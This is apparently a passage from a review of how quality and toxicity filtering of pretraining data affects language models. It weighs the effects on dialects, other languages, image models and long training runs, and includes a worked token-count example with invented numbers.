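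On toxicity, Longpre and colleagues cite two 2021 papers, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* by Xu and others and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* by Welbl and others. Both papers warn that detoxification can make models worse at predicting text from under-represented groups. The detoxification methods in question include data filtering and other techniques.

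Higher perplexity on someone's tweets doesn't show that a model serves them worse. A model might predict a dialect poorly but still answer questions in it well, especially after further training on conversations. To show harm to users, an experiment would have to train models with and without a filter, give both the same requests in different dialects, and compare the answers. None of the studies here does that. The harm they demonstrate is to prediction, and it seems most likely when a filter removes almost all of a group's text.

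### Other languages and image models

Most of these experiments use English. Messmer and colleagues trained filters for other languages that improved MMLU scores, but the filters' training data included MMLU questions, so the result is weak evidence about tasks unlike MMLU. A filter can also misclassify text in another language as low quality, as DataRater did. Removing text in other languages may even worsen a model's English, as the English filter did for the larger models in long runs by Mohri and colleagues.

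Results from image models may not carry over to text. In Goyal and colleagues' work on image-caption models, those trained on the unfiltered pool also overtook those trained on the filtered one after enough training. For image generators, Longpre and colleagues cite two 2022 works by Nichol and others, in which filtering made the output less harmful but could also lower performance or introduce new biases. This trade-off resembles the one in text, though the filters and the forms of harm differ.

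### When filtered models do better on unlike text

Defenders of filtering often argue that a model learns more from each token of clean text, and that this general improvement outweighs the loss of variety. Good evidence supports this argument. Quality filtering improved results in most of the domains in the question-answering table, Dolma's rules lowered perplexity, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues improved on random selection across eight tasks. In the experiments with leverage scores, text selected by DCLM's classifier gave better results than a random sample even on code, although the classifier was trained on general questions and answers.

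One reason is simple arithmetic. Let $r_d$ be the share of a domain that a filter keeps and $\bar r$ the share of all text that it keeps. If training stops before it runs out of filtered text, the model reads

$$\frac{r_d}{\bar r}$$

times as many tokens from the domain as it would without the filter. A filter can therefore remove part of a domain and still give the model more of it to read.

In an example with invented numbers, repair threads make up 1% of a trillion-token pool. A filter meant to remove junk keeps 40% of the pool and 80% of the threads, while one that favours textbook prose keeps 10% of the pool and 2% of the threads.

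| | No filter | Junk filter | Textbook filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens left | 1 trillion | 400 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens of repair threads left | 10 billion | 8 billion | 0.2 billion |
| Thread tokens read in a run of 100 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion | 0.2 billion |

In a short run, the junk filter doubles the number of thread tokens used in training. In a very long run, the number of different thread tokens matters more, and the unfiltered pool has 2 billion more of them. If threads were the only useful text, the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues implies that the unfiltered pool would become the better choice after about 23 passes over it. The textbook filter reduces the number of thread tokens used in a run of any length. It could still improve predictions of threads if it raised general ability enough, since threads and textbooks share most of their vocabulary and grammar.

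This fits the experiments fairly well. Dolma's models were trained on 150 billion tokens from a web collection of more than two trillion, so filtering out junk left room for more useful text of every kind. The C4 models were trained on about one pass through the dataset, and the mildest filter gave the best average score. A filter that removed much more text gave smaller gains and hurt performance on questions about stories the most.

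Mohri and colleagues trained models for much longer and got the opposite result on their three sets of clean prose. The raw pool was mostly other languages, boilerplate and junk, so its distribution differed from that of the test sets. Even so, the larger models trained on it did better on each set than those trained on filtered data.

Ru and colleagues' models did better on arXiv and Wikipedia after training with random tokens, but this is much weaker evidence because there was only one run at each noise level.

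The raw pool also contains far more forum threads, recipes and dialect than the filtered versions. Its advantage on such text should be at least as large as on clean prose, and should appear earlier in training, but Mohri and colleagues didn't include any in their tests. Their result gives no reason to keep the junk in a run that covers only a fraction of the available web once. It does suggest checking what else a filter removes, because longer training won't restore performance on a domain that a strict filter has nearly emptied.
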